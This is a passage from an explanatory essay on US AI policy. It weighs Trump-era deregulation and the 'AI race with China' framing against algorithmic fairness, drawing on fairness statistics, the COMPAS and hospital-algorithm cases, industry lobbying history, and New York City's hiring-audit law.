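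The separate August statement took effect without waiting for the AI proposal. When announcing it, the FTC also relaxed obligations it had imposed on car dealers in earlier discrimination cases. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, treats the two statements as parts of one campaign.

### Which accuracy?

The FTC's theory assumes that an AI system has an accurate output and that correcting for bias moves the system away from it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept this assumption for some systems, such as a program that detects disease, because doctors can check its answers. They think the idea of an accurate output is vaguer for a program that judges job applications, and makes no sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. A newly trained language model only continues text.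 Developers turn it into a usable assistant by training it further on examples and human ratings, so they make value choices before anyone corrects for bias.

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, accuracy has several measures. Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who will probably default. Four numbers describe its performance for any group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who would default.
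- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who would default. It is also called precision.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of defaulters whom the model misses.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these numbers constrain each other:

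FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting the people in a group of *N*. The model correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) defaulters and makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. The product is the number of people it wrongly flags. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who would repay gives the false positive rate.

Now take two groups of 1,000 applicants and a model with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both.

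| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Repayers wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

In the formula, group A's false positive rate is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30, and group B's is 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a person in group A who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B. This inequality follows from the different base rates, not from an agenda hidden in the model, and it disappears only if those rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

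The lender can equalize the false positive rates, but only by changing the share of defaulters it catches or the reliability of its flags. To bring group A's rate down to 13% while keeping flags 70% reliable, the lender would have to catch only 30% of group A's defaulters instead of 70%. It could instead raise group B's rate to 30% by flagging another 120 people who would repay, but flags in group B would then be right only half the time, and nobody in group A would be better off. Choosing either option, or leaving the model alone, means deciding how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with an unpaid loan, and who should bear the model's mistakes.

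Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally predictive for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates. Those rates were based partly on arrests, so differences in policing could have affected them.

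The identity partly supports the administration. A law that required equal false positive rates could force a lender or a court to accept less reliable predictions for some people. But American disparate impact law doesn't require equal error rates, and any alternative that a plaintiff proposes has to work as well as the existing system.

### When the fairer model was more accurate

A 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues shows how correcting for bias can improve a prediction. American hospitals and insurers were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex medical needs. The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

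Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, the Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. At the same level of illness, the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. Missed care therefore lowered their scores, just as better health would have.

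The researchers then simulated giving the same number of programme places to sicker patients. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used race to decide whom to swap, it is more useful as a measure of the problem's size than as a practical remedy. The researchers also trained a model to predict active chronic conditions without using race. Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a comparable model trained on spending.

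Spending was a sensible target for an insurer planning its budget, but a poor one for a hospital looking for its sickest patients. The FTC judges accuracy by the user's objective, and by that test the model trained on illness is more accurate. The correction should therefore not count as deception under the agency's theory. But the researchers found the error by comparing results for Black and white patients, and the FTC objects to disparate impact partly because it requires "race-based analysis of outcomes, which is pernicious". An agency or hospital that followed this view might never look for such an error.

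EPIC describes another case in which bias and inaccuracy were the same fault. In 2023 the FTC took action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops. The agency found that the system had harmed customers, "especially" those who were Black, Asian, Latino or women, and that Rite Aid had failed to test whether the matches were correct. EPIC argues that biased systems are themselves unfair practices under Section 5 because people lose jobs and homes as a result, cannot choose which software screens them, and get no benefit that outweighs the harm.

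The FTC now answers that Congress banned discrimination through separate laws for areas such as credit and housing, and never made Section 5 a general civil rights law. It promises to keep pursuing intentional discrimination where the law allows, and says judges have decades of experience in detecting discrimination behind neutral excuses. That reassurance applies to a manager who hides a prejudice, but it offers little to the patients in Obermeyer's study, because the developer had apparently made an honest mistake.

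The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* denies that addressing bias makes systems less accurate, and cites more than a decade of research. This claim is too broad, since the lending example involves a real trade-off. Whether a correction helps or hurts accuracy depends on where the disparity comes from. A badly chosen target, or errors that nobody tested for, can make a system both unfair and inaccurate. When base rates truly differ between groups, a company has to choose between kinds of error. The company needs to compare results by group to tell which problem it has.

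### The supposed cost to America's lead

Officials have linked these objections to the race. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said in the Justice Department announcement that success in "the AI race" would depend on removing barriers to innovation, and that laws like Colorado's threatened national and economic security. When the FTC (2026) asked for comments, Ferguson said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of "expanding America's global dominance" in AI. Neither official estimated how much the rules had reduced capability or market share.

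A bias correction that made American chatbots noticeably worse could drive customers to foreign rivals, as the Gemini images might have done if Google had not changed course. A rule on tenant screening carries much less of that risk, and the constitutional objection doesn't depend on foreign competition.

The FTC's proposal could also slow American companies. Arnold & Porter warn that it would create legal risk for developers and for customers who adapt their models, and that it does not clearly define terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives." Moriarty notes that the same theory could reach other implied promises, such as that a chatbot recommends products without regard to who paid for advertising. A developer might have to satisfy a state's anti-bias law, draft disclosures for the FTC, and follow the rules of every other country where it sells. The administration is therefore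 willing to constrain AI companies when it dislikes their systems' output, even though it cites the race as a reason to free them from state rules.

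## The case that the race story shields companies from accountability

Officials who say they must free AI companies from regulation to beat China are repeating an argument the companies have made for years. Critics think this framing presents the companies' wish to avoid regulation as a national interest and makes people who ask for fairness look disloyal. These critics include the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race narratives. The law professor Spencer Overton and several civil rights groups make related arguments about the Trump administration.

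### How a private interest becomes a national one

According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, American AI companies get public money and political support when the government treats their success as a matter of national security. They can also portray demands for accountability as harmful to the country, which is a more serious charge than being bad for innovation. They may come to seem too strategically important for the government to let them fail.

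Suppose a tenants' group asks a state to make landlords test their screening software for racial bias. Legislators would normally compare the cost of testing with the number of people the software wrongly rejects. If the vendor replies that the rule would help China, the tenants have to answer a question about national security, a subject in which they have no expertise. The vendor may never have to explain how testing rental software would help a Chinese company.

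Critics also object to who benefits from the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that many prominent people who promote the race stand to gain from it through investments and looser regulation. For example, Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

### The lobbying record

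Technology executives were using the argument well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to New Yorker reporting cited by Transformer.

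Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of users. He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but warned that American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if they could not innovate in such areas. A photographer captured his notes, which included a similar reply to any proposal to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

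Lobbyists then used the argument against other laws, as the AI Now Institute recounts in a 2023 history. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook called several antitrust bills a threat to national security. Politico found that all twelve former defence officials who signed a similar letter had ties to organisations that big technology companies funded or worked with. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited "a global race with China" in objecting to a federal privacy bill. The bill would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data and required large companies to assess the effects of their algorithms.

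The next big target was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered automated decision systems, so it could have blocked state rules on biased hiring software as well as on advanced models. Senator Cruz, who had called for outracing China, championed the moratorium in the Senate. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

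The industry then put more money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta, Facebook's parent company, started two super PACs and funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. By May 2026 China had become an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments about slowing AI down, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*. Industry allies attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scholars, and some blamed Chinese propaganda for local opposition to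 data centres. Experts told Semafor that China was very unlikely to be a meaningful driver of that opposition.

This history is good evidence that companies use the race opportunistically. Requiring consent for facial recognition, breaking up Facebook and testing advanced models for safety would affect competition with China in different ways, yet the objection to each was nearly the same. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the White House and, as Transformer notes, invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

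It is much weaker evidence that the argument persuades lawmakers. Lawmakers rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The privacy bill stalled partly because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would override California's stronger protections. Lobbyists can claim credit for a bill's defeat even when lawmakers had other reasons to oppose it.

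### What senators heard

Companies may also influence lawmakers less directly, by shaping what they believe about AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this influence in six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 under the title "Oversight of AI". The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach first recorded each witness's affiliation, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators repeated. There were three:

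- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman said that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, and added that its current systems could not do so. At a later hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush and doubted that anyone would pause it.
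- **American AI serves American values.** Leach calls this theme "AI nationalism". One chief executive warned senators against adopting China's "state-driven approach" to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons worried about how to promote AI that strengthens democracy when China wanted AI to reinforce its own system.

Leach argues that these beliefs made present harms, including discrimination, seem acceptable in exchange for future benefits. The third belief also made limits on companies seem un-American.

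The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but it can't show that the executives caused this. Leach quotes representative passages without reporting how often each theme came up, and doesn't compare these hearings with others that had fewer industry witnesses. Senators may have got the same ideas from newspapers. Leach also says that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but only 8 of the 21 on the paper's list came solely from technology companies. Another five had partial or former ties to the industry, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to warn about it. The list does support the narrower complaint that nobody spoke for a civil rights organisation.

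Talk of American values did not stop senators from proposing regulation either. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a plan to make developers of advanced models get licences from a new oversight body. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. Leach treats this as a way to limit regulation, and it would have spared developers of general-purpose models. But hiring and lending are particular uses, so a law against algorithmic discrimination would fit Montgomery's request.

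### Whether China is racing

The critics' most important factual claim is that China is not trying to win the race that American companies describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which concludes that Americans and their associates "almost entirely constructed" the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance.

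Chinese policy documents mostly support the claim that China is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but commits to no particular approach. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent.

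Spending also suggests that China is not making a serious attempt at AGI by the American method of training ever larger models. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, raised about $2 billion from investors and a share sale, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which such an attempt would probably require.

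There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they are pursuing AGI. The Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in the AI industry, and Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China's progress as "a broad national effort" that combines state-backed industrial policy with leading companies and a large scientific workforce. A government might also keep quiet about a project it considered decisive, so its public plans aren't conclusive.

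*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) weighs this evidence and finds that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has repeatedly relaxed limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world. The paper warns that the United States might lose a real race, that the race might cause a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI.

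If these critics are right, they have undermined the argument that a few months' delay could hand China permanent dominance, but not the version Trump's advisers usually give, in which winning means market share. China is plainly competing to spread its AI, and its free, downloadable models are a good way to do it. That contest depends on adoption by employers, hospitals and government agencies, and anti-discrimination rules cover the decisions these organizations make. A supporter of deregulation can therefore accept everything in the AI+ Initiative and still worry that rules on deployment will slow American adoption.

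The common claim that Chinese companies face no rules is harder to defend. China has fined Alibaba and Tencent in antitrust cases and passed data protection laws, according to the AI Now Institute's history. China's extensive state surveillance and censorship keep it from being a model of fair AI, but its companies are not unregulated competitors to American ones.

American talk of a race may weaken support for regulation in China too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how race framing could produce the race that Americans fear.

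### Harm to people of Asian descent

Framing AI development as a race could also cause injustice directly, without biased software. Kerry McInerney, who studies AI and race, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that talk of an AI arms race with China is "deeply racialised". Such talk revives the "yellow peril", an old racist fear that East Asians threaten Western civilisation, and treats the rivalry as a clash of civilisations instead of a dispute between two governments. People of Chinese descent in the United States can then come under suspicion because of their ancestry, as can other people of Asian descent, since someone acting on this fear may not know or care who is Chinese.

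The China Initiative shows what this suspicion can lead to. The Justice Department started the programme in 2018 to catch people stealing American technology for China, but prosecutors accused many of the academics they charged of failing to disclose Chinese ties or funding, not of spying. They charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had seen no sign that prejudice influenced any decision, but that grouping cases by country had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

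The programme covered many technologies, so AI rhetoric alone did not cause it, and Chinese theft of trade secrets is a real problem. McInerney's argument is consistent with both points. A prosecutor can pursue theft without treating a scientist's birthplace as grounds for suspicion, but that is harder when public figures describe the rivalry as a war between peoples. In February 2025 Palantir's chief technology officer told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) uses the remark to illustrate the change in tone after DeepSeek released R1. Such talk may also hurt America in the race if it drives away Chinese-born researchers.

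### Exclusion by default

Overton (2026) argues in *Ethnonationalism by Algorithm* that the Trump administration's AI policy, pursued in the name of leadership, advances ethnonationalism, the belief that shared ancestry, culture and language define who belongs to a nation. The main example is the January 2025 order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made it national policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance".

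The argument begins with the government removing safeguards against algorithmic bias and describing work on equity as an ideological threat to innovation. AI systems then default to the dominant patterns in their data, which reproduce racial inequality and favour the majority's culture. Agencies and companies build these systems into their everyday work, so the exclusion persists without any official having to order it, which makes it look neutral.

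The second step has good support, since some of the pymetrics screens and the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black people without using race.

Overton also calls the policies a coordinated legal strategy, which is harder to prove. The administration says it is protecting individuals from racial preferences, and some of its supporters sincerely believe that. But its choices suggest that haste to beat China isn't its only motive. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation with seven priorities, including child protection, copyright and free speech. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, points out that it left out algorithmic bias and discrimination. The administration accepts rules to protect children from AI even during a race, so it needs another reason for leaving out discrimination.

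Civil rights advocates think the administration has disguised that reason. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out protections against disparate impact. Frazier (2025) argues in *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* that the order's reasoning misrepresents how AI models work and what federal law requires.

Overton proposes an Equitable AI in Government Act, which would write fairness and pluralism into the rules for AI that federal agencies and contractors buy and use. It would not cover most private employers or landlords. Overton starts with government because public bodies have a special duty to serve everyone, and because their purchases can influence what developers build for other customers.

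### Motives and claims

A company that profits from a claim may still be right. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China whether or not those sales were good for American security. Transformer's article, whose writer has co-authored work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, concedes that some who warn about China are "true believers with legitimate concerns". It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has backed think tanks that influenced the chip controls under President Biden. If financial ties were enough to discredit an argument, they would also discredit some of the critics' arguments.

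Companies also aren't the only source of the race story. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, found that the framing came largely from governments and policy commentators, who saw AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. Some companies have lost money because of it. *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a "double-edged sword" for the industry because export controls closed a large market to firms such as Nvidia and Oracle. These losses make it less likely that the industry simply invented the story for its own benefit.

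People who believe in the race do not always oppose regulation. Dario Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, but he publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. His company, Anthropic, said that the benefits of SB 1047, as amended, probably outweighed its costs. Both positions concerned regulation in general or the safety of powerful models, so they are weak evidence of whether people who believe in the race will support rules against discrimination.

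Companies can also benefit from the language of equity. Leach cites research by Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, on a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In March 2020 the commission recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure to "democratize" access. Researchers at poorer universities might well have benefited, but the plan also directed public money towards the large-scale AI that the biggest companies were already building, without requiring those companies to test anything for bias.

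## The case that leadership and fairness support each other

The arguments so far mostly assume that making AI fairer slows a country down. Some scholars think it slows a country only a little or even speeds it up, so a government can lead in AI and also keep it from entrenching injustice. They argue that technology rules seldom hold back the countries that adopt them and that the Biden administration pursued both aims in a single executive order. They also point out that rivalry with the Soviet Union helped end legal segregation in the United States.

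### Whether regulation can pay for itself

The idea that rules can help a competitor comes from environmental economics. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that well-designed pollution standards can trigger "innovation offsets", meaning savings and better products that make up for some or all of the cost of complying. This argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, assumes that companies miss profitable improvements until something pushes them to look for them. For example, a factory that has to cut its emissions may discover that it has been venting a solvent it could reuse. The weak version of the hypothesis holds only that regulation prompts innovation, while the strong version holds that regulation raises productivity.

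Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal issue. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* recounts that they pointed out Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and got back less than $2 billion in offsets. They wanted regulators to compare the cost with the benefits of a cleaner environment rather than assume the cost would disappear.

Later research hasn't settled the dispute. Cohen and Tubb's review *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018) covered 103 publications with more than 2,000 estimates, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for whole states, regions or countries than for individual companies or industries. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* overstates these results when it cites the review as confirming that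 environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also calls the evidence inconclusive. These findings suggest that environmental rules often do too little damage to competitiveness for researchers to detect, but they don't show that rules usually make a country more competitive.

Testing for bias can produce something like an innovation offset, as it did when researchers found that the hospital algorithm predicted spending instead of illness. But a test that finds no such error won't offset its cost in this way.

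### Evidence from other industries

Abiri argues that oversight doesn't have to slow AI, but most of the evidence comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where companies test new products under supervision. Participants won authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chooses who takes part, so it may have picked companies that would have attracted investors anyway. Another study Abiri cites put the increase in funding at 15%.

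The example of American drug approval has a different problem, which is that even the faster reviews would be a long wait for an AI developer. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and hold itself to deadlines. A well-funded regulator is clearly faster than a poorly funded one, but DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own.

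Other examples are closer to AI but offer little evidence about rules against bias. IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data came from led to a 58% reduction in the time needed to clear outside data for use. But IBM sells AI governance software, and it adopted the standards by choice. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth in digital assets, not AI.

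China's experience supports both sides. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it, which shows that requiring approval before release can delay a major AI product. But once companies had standardised their paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed the assessment in weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

### Bradford's "false choice"

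Europe is the usual example of a place that lost the race because of regulation. Vance told the Paris summit that the European Union was "late to the race" because of its digital rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American companies for 73%.

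The law professor Anu Bradford accepts that this gap exists but disputes the cause. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes it mainly to four other differences:

- **Markets.** A European start-up that wants to expand across the continent has to deal with many national markets, while an American one starts with a single large market.
- **Capital.** Europe's capital markets are less developed, so growing companies have more trouble raising money.
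- **Bankruptcy.** European laws punish failure more harshly, which discourages founders from taking risks.
- **Immigration.** The EU has no active policy for attracting foreign technical talent, on which American companies rely heavily.

The timing fits this account, since Amazon and Google were already dominant when the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. But Europe had privacy rules before then, so the timing doesn't rule out regulation as a cause.

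Bradford makes a strong case that regulation is not the main reason for Europe's weakness. But a minor cause can still matter in a close race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which relies on Bradford's work, acknowledges that digital rules can impose real costs on smaller companies.

### Who pays for compliance

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated how much the rules would add to the cost of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes hiring and credit software. For an average system, which it assumed was worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000–7,500, or about 5–9% of the system's value in total.

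The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, replied that a small business might have to spend up to €400,000. Most of the difference was the cost of setting up a quality management system, meaning formal procedures for designing, checking and documenting a product. A maker of medical devices would probably have one already, but a three-person start-up would not. Both figures are forecasts that cover far more than bias testing, and the EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

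There is better evidence that other kinds of regulation hurt small companies. American banks' costs rose by more than $50 billion a year after the Dodd-Frank Act tightened financial rules in response to the 2008 crisis. Abiri acknowledges that small banks bore a disproportionate share, and that many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

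Rules can also delay products from large companies. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. The delay involved privacy, not discrimination.

These cases suggest that people who want fairness rules should worry about fixed costs. If every vendor must spend €200,000 on procedures, a company selling 1,000 licences spends €200 per licence and one selling ten spends €20,000. Such a rule would strengthen the biggest companies. A government could reduce this effect by providing free testing software or requiring less paperwork from small vendors, but exempting them from testing altogether would do little for applicants.

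### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year. Employers must publish selection ratios by race and sex and tell applicants about the tool, but they don't have to reach any particular ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore skip the audit by deciding that a recruiter's opinion counts as much as the score, while another employer using the same software may have to publish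 one.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, which is why the researchers coined the term "null compliance". The employer might not use AI, might consider its tool exempt, or might have hidden a bad result. Publishing a low ratio can give applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, which can cost the employer much more than the city's fines of, in theory, up to $547,500 a year.

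Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities later collected every audit they could find. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counted 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Most audits reported no result that would fail the four-fifths test. But many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the paper showed that including those data could often have pushed a tool below the threshold.

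The city did little to find violations. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller, who reviews how public bodies perform, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

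New York is weak evidence that fairness rules are harmless. The city has more than 2,000 AI start-ups, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it a leading hub for the industry. But most employers could ignore the city's rule, so New York's experience doesn't show how a binding one would affect developers. The rule also applies to employers hiring in New York, so a developer would gain little by moving its offices elsewhere.

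Even this weak rule led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools, although the city wasn't enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That is a loss only if the tools were better than the people they would have replaced.

The calculations in a bias audit cost little. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing company built to run the city's tests automatically. They had more trouble with the data, including its reliability and which groups it covered. An employer therefore pays mainly to collect good data and to deal with what the audit finds.

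The city may soon provide a better test. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden, now runs the agency that enforces the law, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If more employers publish complete audits and still use AI, supporters will have better evidence that the costs are manageable.

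### Whether bias testing delays frontier AI

A delay to any task on a project's critical path delays the whole project, while other tasks can slip somewhat without changing the finish date. The most advanced AI models depend on chips, electricity, training and research. Most anti-discrimination rules apply later, when an employer or lender uses a finished model to make decisions about people.

Suppose a developer spends three months training a model and then six weeks testing its security. Running a four-week bias test alongside the security tests doesn't change the release date, but if a regulator requires the developer to finish the security tests before starting the bias test, the model comes out four weeks later. A New York-style audit doesn't delay the developer, because an auditor measures how applicants fare when a particular tool scores them.

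Bias testing could still delay a frontier model if regulators had to approve the model before release, as in China, or if its developer had to retrain it after a bad result. Testing could also take time from engineers who would otherwise improve the model. Neither problem arises when a landlord audits tenant-screening software that is already on sale.

Audits can still delay adoption, which matters if winning the race means gaining market share. New York's law bars employers from using a covered tool that hasn't been audited recently. Supporters of audits would need to show that greater trust or fewer errors make up for any lost sales, and the law hasn't provided that evidence because it has been too easy to avoid.

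### Leadership and civil rights in one order

President Biden tried to pursue both aims with Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023 and published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its purpose clause describes AI as a way to make the world "more prosperous, productive, innovative, and secure", but warns that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation.

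To strengthen American leadership, Biden told officials to set up a pilot programme to give researchers computing power and data, and to make it easier for foreign AI experts to come to the United States. Developers had to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more computation than any publicly known model had used at the time. In a separate section on equity and civil rights, Biden told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of discrimination laws involving AI. He also asked the housing department to write guidance on tenant screening and the labour department to write guidance for federal contractors that used AI in hiring. Both published their guidance in spring 2024.

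The two sets of instructions hardly interfered with each other. A housing lawyer explaining how existing law applied to landlords wasn't using chips or engineers that OpenAI needed. Sacks complained in January 2025 that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" regardless of whether China would do the same. But the order's civil rights section mostly required agencies to explain and enforce laws that already applied to companies.

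Biden's officials may still have cared much more about leadership than fairness. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with the president's "high command" came back to China, according to Transformer. They described each move as designed to keep China from getting ahead in AI, and summarised the officials' view as "nothing else matters". That month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned publicly in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

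The private remarks come from unnamed people and are partly the reporters' paraphrase. National security officials naturally talk about foreign rivals, and housing department staff might have answered differently. Still, the report is a reason not to treat the order as proof that the administration valued both aims equally. The order showed that a government can pursue both when they seldom conflict, but not which one Biden's advisers would have sacrificed if a fairness rule had threatened to delay an important model.

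Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The civil rights laws it relied on remained in force, but agencies no longer had instructions to apply them to AI.

### When rivalry advanced equality

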